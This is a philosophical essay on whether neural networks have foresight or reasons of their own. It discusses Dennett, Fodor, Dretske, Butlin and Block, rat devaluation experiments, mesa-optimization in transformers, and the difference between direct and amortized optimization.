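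De Waal's assumption is more plausible for chimpanzees than it would be for a neural network, because chimpanzees have brains and an evolutionary history much like ours. A chess network and a human player might agree on the knight move but have very little else in common. De Waal's view is still a starting assumption rather than a finding, though, and Dennett's own assumption is narrower than it may sound. He thinks that mammals, birds, fish and even many invertebrates can sort through their options before acting, and points out that Skinner's followers never showed that pigeons can't. He wants evidence only for the further claim that animals understand the reasons in the way humans do.

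### If everything adapted has reasons

Hearts, bottle caps and cuckoos all have features that are there for a reason. If a network's behaviour has a rationale in this sense too, that doesn't reveal whose foresight, if anyone's, produced it. The intentional stance can seem to make this even harder to tell. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, complains that Dennett allows it to apply even to thermostats. One could say that a thermostat closed its switch because it perceived the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought closing the switch would warm it up.

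The *New Savanna* post adds that free-floating rationales are redundant because biologists can already describe the pattern of selection without them. It expresses doubt that calling part of the pattern a rationale makes anything more predictable. Dennett defends these rationales, in a passage the post also quotes, as no more ghostly than numbers or centres of gravity. Asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists to calculate with them.

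The comparison with a centre of gravity answers the suspicion that rationales are mysterious, and it helps to answer the charge that they are useless. An object's centre of gravity helps to predict when it will tip over, and the cuckoo's rationale also supports a prediction. If food became so plentiful that rivals did a chick no harm, selection would no longer maintain the habit of ejecting eggs.

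Dennett separates whether a behaviour has a reason from who, if anyone, represents that reason. The cuckoo is near one extreme, and a murderer who knows exactly what he is doing and why is near the other. Researchers have to find out where other cases fall. Dennett also thinks that foresight comes from representing reasons, and that natural selection has no foresight. He can therefore attribute reasons widely without attributing foresight as widely, which answers the objection. But it also means that researchers can't use free-floating rationales to identify which systems have foresight, and need evidence about what a system represents.

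Bennett suggests a stricter rule for when to credit an animal with thoughts. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, one kind of stimulus leads to one kind of movement, so there's no need to mention beliefs or desires. Another animal might get food in many different ways, in response to many different cues. If these situations have in common only that the animal can do something to get food, and its movements only that they tend to get it, an explanation that leaves out the goal of getting food will miss what unites the behaviour. A thermostat, like the sea creature, doesn't meet this condition.

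The rule would exclude many trivial cases, but a long enough list of cues and responses might satisfy it, which is the usual weakness of behavioural tests. A network that passes is a good candidate for patching experiments.

### Doors or red things

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different problem in a 2007 *London Review of Books* article attacking adaptationism, the practice of explaining traits by what natural selection favoured them for. Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (2007) covers the ensuing argument. Fodor asked whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. In the snow, white bears match their surroundings, so the same bears survive either way. *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, by the cognitive scientist Harnad, summarizes Fodor as holding that only minds can select, and that the theory of natural selection can't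 support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. If Fodor is right, there is no fact about which of two coinciding reasons explains a trait, which is a problem for free-floating rationales.

The maze agent that has only ever seen red doors faces the same problem, and its case is simple enough to state exactly. Suppose that nothing except the doors was red during training. Let τ be a path the agent might take. R_door(τ) is 1 if the path ends at a door and 0 otherwise, and R_red(τ) is 1 if it ends at something red and 0 otherwise. In the training mazes these are equal for every possible path, so at every stage of training

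∇_θ E[R_door(τ)] = ∇_θ E[R_red(τ)]

Here E is the average over the paths the agent takes with parameters θ, and ∇_θ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to increase that average. If the programmer had rewarded red things instead of doors and used the same random numbers, every update would have been the same and training would have produced the same network. So we can't tell from training alone whether it shaped the agent to reach doors or red things.

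Unlike the polar bear, the agent had a programmer, who meant it to reach doors. That intention may settle the agent's purpose, but it made no difference to any update to the network, so it doesn't settle what the network pursues.

Dennett, who had been arguing with Fodor about related questions since the 1980s, partly resists this objection and partly accepts it. He resists it where the two properties have different effects. Every heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but he maintains that selection favoured hearts for the pumping. An animal could have survived with a silent heart that pumped, but not with one that only thumped. Prospect's review of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, a later book by Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, makes a similar point: helpful traits tend to spread, even if useless ones such as the thumping sometimes come along with them. The same reasoning seems to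 apply to the polar bear, since a white coat wouldn't hide a bear in a dark forest.

One could try this with the maze agent. The training program checked for doors, so it would have rewarded reaching a blue door but not a red chair. In that sense, training rewarded reaching doors. But this depends on what the program would have rewarded in other mazes. In the mazes the agent actually saw, pursuing red things would have earned as much reward as pursuing doors.

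Dennett accepts that when nothing favours one interpretation over another, there is no further fact about which is right. His example is an American vending machine that accepts quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa was a coin that such machines couldn't distinguish from a quarter. If the new owner chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting one is no longer a mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. If it arrived by accident and nobody has yet chosen it for anything, there may be no right answer about which coin it is detecting. Dennett thinks the same is true of animals, and even of human thoughts. Fodor wanted the meanings of thoughts, at least, to be more definite.

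Even if nothing in the maze agent's training settles what it pursues, researchers can still find out what the network does now by giving it a maze with a blue door and a red chair. Bennett objects to Dennett's claim that crediting an animal with thoughts depends on facts about its evolution. He thinks it depends on how the animal behaves and would behave in various environments. People explained one another's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection. Bennett's view seems right for the maze agent too. If the agent reliably heads for red things wherever they are, that is good evidence about what it pursues, whatever the programmer intended.

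The result might also be unclear. The agent could wander between the door and the chair, or go to whichever is nearer, and then it would be hard to avoid Dennett's verdict that there is no further fact. He doesn't think the agent's history of learning could supply one, and on this he disagrees with the philosopher Fred Dretske.

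## Dretske's view that learning makes a reason the learner's own

Dretske thinks that what an animal has learned can determine what its inner states mean and make the reasons for its behaviour its own. He argues for this in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), where he asks how beliefs and desires can explain what people do if nerves and muscles already account for every movement. He answers that the two kinds of explanation address different questions about the same behaviour.

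Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the difference with the thermostat in his house, which turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that sets the process off. The thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because someone wired it to the heater. That wiring is the structuring cause, which set up the system so that this trigger has this effect.

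*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) gives a stranger example. On a warm day, a friend's garage door opens because it is connected to a thermostat. A visitor could learn how the thermostat's metal strip bent, closed the circuit and started the motor, and still wonder why anyone had connected the door to a thermostat. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out, or the connection was made as a joke.

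Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, uses a computer mouse to distinguish triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes. In the knight puzzle, the position on the board triggers the network's preference for the sacrifice, and training is a structuring cause because it explains why that position produces that preference.

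### How an inner state acquires a function

Dretske begins with indication, which does not require a mind. A tree's unusually wide fifth ring indicates that it grew vigorously that year. In Dretske's strict sense, one thing indicates another only if the first guarantees the second under fixed background conditions. Representation also requires a function. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is left, so it can misrepresent the level when it sticks.

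An engineer gives the gauge its function, but Dretske needs to explain how a state in an animal's brain could get one without an engineer. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. A brain state, C, indicates the light from the start but doesn't yet make the rat press. Eventually the rat happens to press while the light is on and gets food. After enough repetitions, C starts to cause pressing. If food hadn't depended on the light, C wouldn't have gained this control, so the fact that C indicates the light helps explain why C causes pressing. According to Dretske, this is how C acquires the function of indicating the light and becomes a simple belief that the light is on.

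Dretske explains desire similarly. As Ludwig describes the view, a basic desire for food is the tendency of such links to form when a movement brings food.

On Dretske's view, the rat has its own reason to press because its experience linked C to pressing, and did so because of what C indicated. The rat doesn't have to compare pressing with other options or score them, so a system can have a reason without doing any search.

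### Why instincts don't count

A newly hatched cuckoo also has inner states that respond to an egg beside it and cause it to push the egg out of the nest. Natural selection explains why there are cuckoos with this instinct, but Dretske denies that it explains why this particular cuckoo has it.

Suppose a choir admits only people who can sing a high C. Its admission policy explains why everyone in it can sing the note, but not how any one member became able to. Similarly, selection made cuckoos that push more common, but it didn't rewire any of them. The chick pushes because of its genes and development, whereas the rat's wiring changed during its life because of what its own inner state indicated.

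Dennett has objected that it isn't clear why the link has to come from learning rather than evolution or design. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, considers the reply that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. The flowers of the scarlet gilia, for example, change colour at the height of summer, so the plant must have an inner state correlated with the season. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying. He suggests an agent may also need some independence from the information that went into its original form, but he grants Dretske the point without claiming to have fully justified it.

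The choir example shows a real difference in how the wiring came about, but Dennett could accept this difference and still doubt that it determines who holds a reason.

### Does training resemble evolution or a lifetime of learning?

Dretske's distinction matters for neural networks because training could fall on either side of it. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist systems.

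Butlin argues that training is learning. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier that changes in response to feedback and gets better at labelling pictures. Unlike natural selection, which acts on populations, training acts on a single network that persists as its connections change in response to its own errors.

The changes also depend on what the network's inner states indicate. Let c be the activation of one unit in a classifier, and let w be the strength of its connection to the score for the label "panda". With the usual loss function for classifiers, gradient descent changes w after each picture by

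Δw = −η c (p − y)

Here η is the step size, p is the probability the network gave to "panda", and y is 1 if the picture shows a panda and 0 otherwise. Suppose p is 0.2. If c is 1, w increases by 0.8η when the picture shows a panda and decreases by 0.2η when it shows something else. If c is 0, w doesn't change. The connection therefore tends to grow if the unit is active mainly for pandas. This is close to what Dretske requires, since the unit gains control over the output because of what it indicates.

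Training adjusts existing connections, whereas an electrician connects a thermostat to something new. Lockery and Stich argue that this difference shouldn't matter to Dretske, because the important question is why one connection changed rather than another. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, touching a spout called the siphon makes the animal withdraw its gill. If experimenters repeatedly pair activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, that neuron's existing connection to the neuron controlling the muscle gets stronger, while an unpaired neuron's connection doesn't.

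In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) instead compare training to evolution. They discuss theories on which what a state represents depends on its function, which in turn depends on its history. Toads, for example, have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Selection favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies, so on one such theory they represent small, dark, moving objects.

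Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives language models the right kind of history, because weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to persist, just as helpful traits are in evolution. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training moves weights towards lower loss, but they think this difference is irrelevant because both processes establish a goal and distinguish normal from abnormal ways of pursuing it.

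They seem to be right about theories that accept either kind of history, but the difference matters to Dretske. A mutation happens regardless of what the organism's inner states indicate, whereas in the formula above, the unit's activity helps determine the change.

A history of selection also doesn't show what any particular activation represents. Goldstein and Levinstein rely on other evidence for that, such as studies of Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing those activations changed the moves it predicted.

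There are other reasons to compare training to evolution. A hungry rat already likes food, and the experimenter controls only when it gets some. A network has no such liking at the start of training, and the criterion for its success is part of the training program. If a desire is a tendency to form links when a certain result occurs, as Dretske thinks, then the desire seems to belong to the training program too. One could treat the network and the training program as a single learner, but developers usually remove the training program before people use the network, so people would be using only part of that learner.

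Developers also usually stop updating a system's weights after training. Butlin doesn't think this stops the system from acting, because whether an output is an action depends on how the system came to produce it. This seems right, since someone who lost the ability to form new memories could still make coffee for the reasons they had learned before.

Copies are a harder case, because a company can train one network and then run thousands of copies that never went through training. Unless a copy learns something from its prompt, all its dispositions are inherited, like the cuckoo's. Butlin says that his claims are about particular implementations rather than abstract algorithms, so he can't avoid this problem by treating all the copies as one algorithm. He also accepts that an exact replica of a person that formed by chance wouldn't immediately be an agent.

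A copied network isn't a chance replica, though, because its weights result from the original's learning. If the original has its own reasons, it would be odd if moving a file to another computer removed them. Training is therefore more like learning for the network that is trained, but Dretske's view needs an extra principle to explain how copies can inherit that network's reasons.

### What a history of learning leaves open

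Lockery and Stich call indication a promiscuous relation because one state can indicate many things. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat, so birds learn to avoid them. The birds then also avoid viceroys, which look like monarchs but are, Lockery and Stich assume, harmless. The inner state that causes the birds to avoid these butterflies indicates monarchs, but it also indicates the larger class of monarchs and viceroys, and the smaller class of foul-tasting monarchs.

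Lockery and Stich argue that on Dretske's account, the bird's state represents only the foul-tasting monarchs, because the bird learned from those alone. They think this can't be right. Suppose a rat gets food for only some of its presses while the light is on. By the same reasoning, its inner state would represent only the flashes of light that came with food, even though the rat can't distinguish these from the others. If the state instead represents everything that triggers it, the bird isn't making a mistake when it avoids a viceroy, and the state can never misrepresent anything.

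The maze agent has the same problem. Any inner state that guided it to red doors during training indicated both doors and red things, so Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't settle which the state represents. Lockery and Stich still think he has found something useful for animal psychology. To explain why one hungry bird avoids viceroys while another of the same species eats them, researchers need to know what happened to each bird as well as how its brain works.

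Ludwig objects that C acquires its function only once it already causes pressing, so its function can't explain why it came to cause pressing. C came to cause pressing because it had indicated the light.

Even that may be too generous to Dretske. The rat's brain changed because C, a press and some food occurred together on particular occasions. It made no difference whether C would also have indicated the light on other occasions. Similarly, the formula for Δw includes only the values for pictures that the network actually processed. This undermines Dretske's attempt to show that the meaning of an inner state helps cause behaviour. It is less damaging to the claim that the rat's reason comes from its own experience, since those occasions were part of the rat's life.

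Ludwig also imagines discovering that someone has existed for only five minutes. People would still explain this person's actions by citing the person's reasons, so ordinary explanations of behaviour don't seem to be about past learning. A newly started copy of a network is a real example.

His other main objection is that beliefs don't have fixed effects. If Ludwig believes that you have insulted him, he might insult you back, start planning your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. A learned link between one state and one movement can't explain this range of responses. In chess, a representation of the rook reaching h4 might make White want to sacrifice the knight, but it should make Black look for a defence.

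*Content, intention, and explanation* makes the related criticism that even if Dretske can explain individual behaviours, his theory has trouble with longer sequences in which each step contributes to a goal. In the knight puzzle, giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

### Learning from what an action leads to

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to satisfy. AlexNet learns to produce the output "panda" because one of its inner states is correlated with pandas, but it doesn't pursue any goal. During training, it receives the correct label for each picture, and its answers have no effect on which picture comes next.

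In reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards instead of correct answers, and its actions affect what it encounters next. One of Butlin's examples is DQN, which reached human-level performance on Atari games. It learns estimates Q(s, a) of how much total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

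R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose opening a gate earns nothing but leads to a room where picking up a coin earns 10 points. DQN first learns that picking up the coin is worth about 10. If γ is 0.9 and DQN's estimate for opening the gate is still 0, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 the next time it opens the gate, so that estimate will rise.

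Butlin proposes that a system is an agent only if its outputs come from a process that includes learning and is sensitive to this kind of instrumental value. Suppose someone trains another network to copy DQN's choices. Even if it behaves exactly as DQN does, Butlin doesn't count it as an agent, because its training took no account of what its actions led to. Language models in their first stage of training aren't agents either, since they learn to predict the next word of existing text. His argument doesn't rule out that later fine-tuning by reinforcement learning could make them agents.

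The policy network in the knight puzzle seems to fail this test, because it learned to reproduce an earlier model's search results. Yet its choice of the knight move depends on information about the later rook move. DQN passes the test, although it can choose an action using only its current estimates, without representing where the action leads.

Butlin is defining agency rather than foresight, so this isn't an objection to him. He says his account of goals isn't meant to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. But Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment are capable of a further form of agency, which one may reasonably call action for reasons.

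### Habit and goal-directed action

A trained rat might press a lever because it wants food and expects pressing to bring it. Or the sight of the lever might trigger the press because pressing brought food in the past. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. Learning can produce either, so a suitable history of learning doesn't show that an animal is acting to bring about an outcome it expects.

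Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether or not they pressed. They then paired one food with illness, so that some rats became averse to the food they had worked for and others to the free food. Finally, they gave the rats access to the lever but delivered no food. The rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

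The rats became ill after eating, not after pressing, so they had no chance to learn that pressing led to illness. Both groups became ill, so general effects of the illness can't explain the difference between them. Because no food arrived during the test, the rats couldn't discover by pressing that the lever now produced something unpleasant. The simplest explanation is that they connected pressing with a particular food and took that food's new value into account.

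A later study, *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, used a similar procedure. On each of three days, rats received 40 free deliveries of the food they had worked for, followed by an injection of either lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, or saline. A day after the last session, the rats had ten minutes with the lever and no food. The next day they could earn food again for 15 minutes, so the experimenters could check that it had lost its value. Without this check, a rat that kept pressing might still like the food.

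One can model a habit as a stored value, Q(press), that changes only when the rat presses and something does or doesn't follow. A goal-directed rat instead works out the value of pressing from what it expects:

V(press) = P(food | press) × U(food)

P is the probability that pressing brings food, and U is how much the rat now values that food. Suppose P is 0.8 and U is 1, which makes V 0.8, and Q is also 0.8. If illness lowers U to −0.5, V falls to −0.4 before the rat touches the lever again, while Q is still 0.8. The lack of food during the test will gradually lower Q, but this happens in both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them.

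After long training, devaluation can lose its effect, and rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. Dickinson (1985) argues that this happens because a rat pressing at a steady, high rate no longer experiences how changes in its behaviour affect the food it gets, not because of the amount of training itself. In support, he reports that even limited training tends to produce habits if pressing more often does little to increase the supply of food. The same activity can therefore be an action or a habit, depending on the training.

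Long training doesn't always have this effect. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Long training alone therefore doesn't show that a behaviour has become a habit.

Habitual behavior can also vary with the signal an animal receives. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press different levers in response to different signals. When no food was available, rats with an aversion to the food still chose the correct levers and pressed as much as the other rats. Once pressing produced food again, the rats with the aversion pressed less.

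These rats seem to satisfy Dretske's conditions, since they had learned to let inner states that indicated the signals control which lever they pressed. But the food's current value didn't affect their pressing until they received some. "Because pressing brings food" explains how they acquired the behaviour, and in that sense the reason comes from their own lives. It doesn't follow that a representation of food was guiding them when they pressed. Some may have expected food, but if that expectation didn't affect their pressing, it was look-ahead without foresight.

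### Devaluing an outcome for a network

To run a similar test on a network, researchers would need to change an outcome's value without training the network on the action that leads to it. Suppose an agent has learned that one lever produces coins and another produces equally valuable keys. Researchers could put it in a room without levers and penalize it for picking up coins. They would then freeze its weights and return it to the levers, with neither lever now producing anything. If it preferred the key lever, this would suggest that its choice depended on what it expected each lever to produce.

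The researchers would also need a control agent that learned to avoid keys instead. Parts of the network that recognize coins may also affect how it responds to levers, so the extra training could change its choices by accident. If each agent turned away from the lever whose product had lost value, an accident would be a less plausible explanation. Afterwards, the researchers should check that each agent avoids the devalued object when it can pick it up directly.

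Alternatively, researchers could keep the weights fixed throughout and include each object's current value in the network's input. But if coins had often lost their value during training, the network might have learned a direct rule for avoiding the coin lever whenever the input showed such a loss. It would then pass the test with an amortized policy. Researchers could make this less likely by changing only the values of other objects during training, then testing the network with a loss in the value of coins.

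Butlin describes a system called R-Max that would pass such a test if someone changed the value of coins in its records. It stores where each action leads and how much reward to expect in each situation, then calculates several steps ahead before acting. DQN would probably fail unless its extra training happened to change its estimates for the levers, which summarize what pulling them used to be worth. Failure would be ambiguous for other networks, because a network might represent the coins it expects but be unable to combine this with the coins' new value.

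Chess is harder to test this way because checkmate always has the same value. Researchers could change the position so that the rook can't reach h4, but a network that relied on a shortcut might respond to the new arrangement of pieces without representing the mate. Patching the activations that seem to represent the rook's arrival avoids this problem, but it doesn't test whether the network would change its choice if that outcome became undesirable.

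## Whether search is necessary or sufficient for foresight

The three views disagree about search. On the search view, a network has foresight of its own only if it compares options by a criterion it represents. Dretske's rat can have its own reason for pressing the lever without comparing options. Dennett's babies may refuse to crawl onto the glass because the thought of it frightens them, without comparing it with any other option. Search isn't necessary for foresight if a creature can act on a represented future in this way, and it isn't sufficient if a system can search without representing anything that lies ahead.

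The two properties can combine in four ways:

| | A represented future guides what it does | No represented future guides what it does |
|---|---|---|
| **It searches** | A chess program that explores lines of play | A transformer that fits a rule to its prompt |
| **It doesn't search** | A missile that steers for a calculated meeting point | A table of perfect tic-tac-toe moves |

The chess program generates moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best prospects. A neural network can do something similar. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, whose designers built a tree search into the network so that it values each action partly by the states it predicts will follow. Such systems can count as having foresight under all three views, but the remaining entries are more contentious.

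### Fitting a rule to the prompt

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although its parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Its hypothesis is that training a transformer to predict the next item in a series also gives it a learning procedure of its own. As the transformer reads its prompt, this procedure fits a small model to the examples. The small model exists only in the transformer's activations, and the transformer uses it to make its prediction.

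Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3 on its own. The small model has one weight, w, and predicts that each second number is w times the first. Least squares scores a weight by its squared errors on the pairs:

L(w) = ½(2 − w)² + ½(4 − 2w)²

If w starts at 0, the loss is 10 and its gradient is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. One gradient step at a rate of 0.2 gives

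w = 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2

The loss is now 0, and the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

A transformer could get this answer from a single attention layer, the component that combines information from different places in the prompt. The layer compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one, then adds up "values" from those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. In a simplified version called linear attention, the match is just the product of key and query. Let the keys be 1 and 2, the values 2 and 4, and the query 3. With a scaling factor of 0.2, the layer computes

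0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6

Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one linear attention layer with suitable parameters and suitably arranged inputs always gives the same result as one gradient step on the squared error.

The rate of 0.2 happens to suit these pairs because it equals 1/(1² + 2²). The pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8) follow the same rule, but the same rate would overshoot to w = 8 and predict 24. Von Oswald and colleagues show that additional layers can correct this by rescaling the query to suit the inputs in the prompt. Here they would divide the query, 3, by 2² + 4² = 20 to get 0.15, which multiplied by 2 × 4 + 4 × 8 = 40 gives 6 again.

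This procedure improves a candidate according to a criterion, so calling it optimization is reasonable, and von Oswald and colleagues borrow the term "mesa-optimizer" for it. But the criterion covers only pairs already in the prompt. The procedure doesn't evaluate what would happen if the transformer answered 6, or check whether another answer would lead to a better result.

Predicting the next item in a series is a form of look-ahead, but foresight also requires choosing something because of the prediction. The series 1, 2, 4 contains the same two pairs, and the fitted weight predicts that 8 comes next. But the procedure chose that weight because it fitted the past, and the transformer doesn't choose anything because of the 8. A trading program that used the same arithmetic to forecast tomorrow's price and bought shares because of the forecast would have foresight.

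### How often transformers learn this way

The proof shows that a transformer could contain such a procedure, but not that training produces one. Von Oswald and colleagues looked for signs of it in transformers they trained on artificial series. In their theory, a transformer has to bring neighbouring items together before it can fit a rule to them. After training, simple probes could read the previous item almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer. This matches the theory's prediction, but a transformer might bring neighbours together for other reasons.

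Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, studied a transformer with one linear attention layer, trained on series that each apply a fixed transformation repeatedly to a starting item. They proved that the trained transformer performs one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem if its parameters begin in a particular arrangement and the starting items meet a certain condition. Starting items whose coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, for example, meet this condition. Without such a condition, or some restriction on the parameters, the trained transformer generally does something other than ordinary gradient descent.

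Even when training produces the gradient step, the predictions can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that the learned procedure fails to recover the rule behind the series when the starting items come from a standard normal distribution. The pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8) give some idea of why, since one fixed step can't suit inputs of every size.

Later papers have extended the idea. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that many earlier results concern what transformers can express, and examines what they can learn through training when they write out intermediate steps. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples by a form of gradient descent, and *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) makes a similar claim about mirror descent, a related method. *Context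 Collapse* (2026) summarizes the case for this explanation, but its main evidence still comes from transformers trained on linear regression.

A model trained on ordinary text might learn from its prompt in other ways. Von Oswald and colleagues mention induction heads, a two-layer mechanism that can continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it last time. This copying needs no optimization, so it remains uncertain how much of what large language models do with their prompts is optimization. But a small transformer that fits least squares is enough to show that search can occur without foresight.

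### Good moves from a table

A table could list a perfect move for every position in tic-tac-toe. Each of the nine squares holds an X, an O or nothing, so the table needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries. If X opens in a corner, the entry for O is the centre, because after any other reply X can eventually make two threats at once and O can block only one. The table only pairs positions with moves and contains nothing about threats, but someone watching a machine play from it might think the machine had foreseen the double threat.

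The table's author might have worked out every entry by searching through the possible games, in which case someone or something looked ahead before the machine played. Alternatively, a program could have started with random entries and kept changing the ones that led to losses, and perhaps nobody ever looked ahead. Both methods could produce the same table, so the machine lacks foresight either way, though there is someone else to credit with foresight only in the first case.

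In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagines a far larger table, which would let a machine hold a sensible conversation by teletype for an hour. Two people could type only finitely many conversations in that time. Suppose a team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

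Block says this machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it for exactly that point in the conversation. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance of his play comes from the grandmasters.

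In a sense, Block's machine contains a good deal of look-ahead. When it picks a conversation, it has the whole conversation on its tape, including remarks that nobody has made yet. But those later remarks don't affect its reply, because it chooses at random from the conversations that match so far. The machine also searches its list, but only for a match. Hubinger and colleagues wouldn't count this as optimization, because they hold that a model that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer.

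Block credits the conversation machine's intelligence to its programmers because they supplied its particular replies. He argues that this does not commit him to crediting programmers for every intelligent machine they build. If a machine had general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it.

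*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows it to be unintelligent. Even if that is right for conversation, the claim would be hard to extend to tic-tac-toe, because a table can cover the whole game and play exactly as a careful searcher would.

### Optimizing now or beforehand

Trained networks aren't usually tables, since they can respond to inputs they have never met. A forum post, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, offers a more useful comparison for them. Direct optimization works out a good response to the situation at hand:

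a = argmax_a′ U(s, a′)

Here s is the situation, a′ ranges over the possible actions, and U scores each of them. Amortized optimization instead learns from many situations sᵢ for which good actions aᵢ are already available:

φ* = argmin_φ Σᵢ ℓ(f_φ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

The function f_φ turns a situation into an action, and ℓ measures how far that action is from the good one. Training finds the parameters φ*, and the system can then respond to a new situation s by calculating f_φ*(s). This approach is called "amortized" because it spreads a large initial computation over many uses that each require little computation.

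With enough time, a program that searches through chess moves can play well from the rules alone. An amortized player would need examples from millions of games, and how well it plays in a new position depends on how well its learned function generalizes. Many systems use both methods. AlphaGo, for instance, uses a learned policy to guide its search toward promising moves.

Direct optimization needn't involve predictions, because U might score a finished product, as in the program that picks captions for photographs. In the comments on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, one reader describes a language model that generates several answers to a question and a scoring model that picks the best, which is direct optimization. Developers can instead use the scoring model to train the language model until a single answer usually scores well, which is amortized optimization. In either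 case, the scoring model could rate the text without predicting what will happen when someone reads it.

Conversely, f_φ might compute a prediction as it maps the situation to an action. A chess policy trained on an engine's evaluations is amortized, but it might still represent a later move. The distinction between direct and amortized optimization concerns when the optimizing happens, and either kind can involve foresight.

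The post suggests that a powerful direct optimizer would be hard to fit inside current networks, because they compute each output in a fixed number of steps and can't easily branch or repeat. One commenter thinks this is too confident, since nobody knows what kind of architecture direct optimization requires. The same commenter argues that language models probably do something close to search, because they succeed at imitating people with goals. A second commenter replies that the models may have learned heuristics whose results merely look goal-directed. The second commenter is right that the behaviour doesn't show which explanation is correct. Even if the post is correct, a network with too few steps to compare many futures could still have enough to represent one.

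### Steering by a single prediction

Demski's *Selection vs Control* separates two things that people call optimization. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each, and put forward only the best. A control process gets just one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer by its sensor readings and can't go back to try another path. A chess program does both, because it selects among possible moves before playing one in a real game, where it can't take the move back.

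Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers selection and leaves out control. Demski doubts that this is obviously right, and points to missiles that use a simple model of the world to track their targets. If such a missile gets its course from a formula, it has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even though it calculates how to hit a target that its model represents. Demski isn't sure that real missiles work this way, but such a missile is easy to describe.

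Suppose the target is 400 metres due north of the missile and moving east at 30 metres per second. The missile flies at 50 metres per second. If both keep a constant speed and direction, they can meet after t seconds, where

(50t)² = 400² + (30t)²

This gives t = 10, so the meeting point is 400 metres north and 300 metres east of where the missile is now. The missile steers for that point, although the target hasn't reached it yet. If someone changed the target's speed in the missile's memory, the missile would steer for a different point. The missile therefore represents a possible future and acts on it, but it doesn't compare one course with another.

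A simpler missile could follow the same path. Since the missile and its target both move east at 30 metres per second, the target stays due north of the missile throughout the flight. A missile built to turn until the direction to its target stopped changing would settle on this course without representing the meeting point. Neither missile searches, so the search view can't distinguish the first missile, which has foresight, from the simpler one, which doesn't.

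The missile's engineers didn't know where this particular target would be in ten seconds, whereas Block's programmers had thought of every reply. The engineers supplied a general method, just as the designers of a chess program supply its method of searching. If the chess program's foresight doesn't belong to its designers for that reason, the foresight in the missile's formula shouldn't belong to the engineers, though a defender of that view might say it does.

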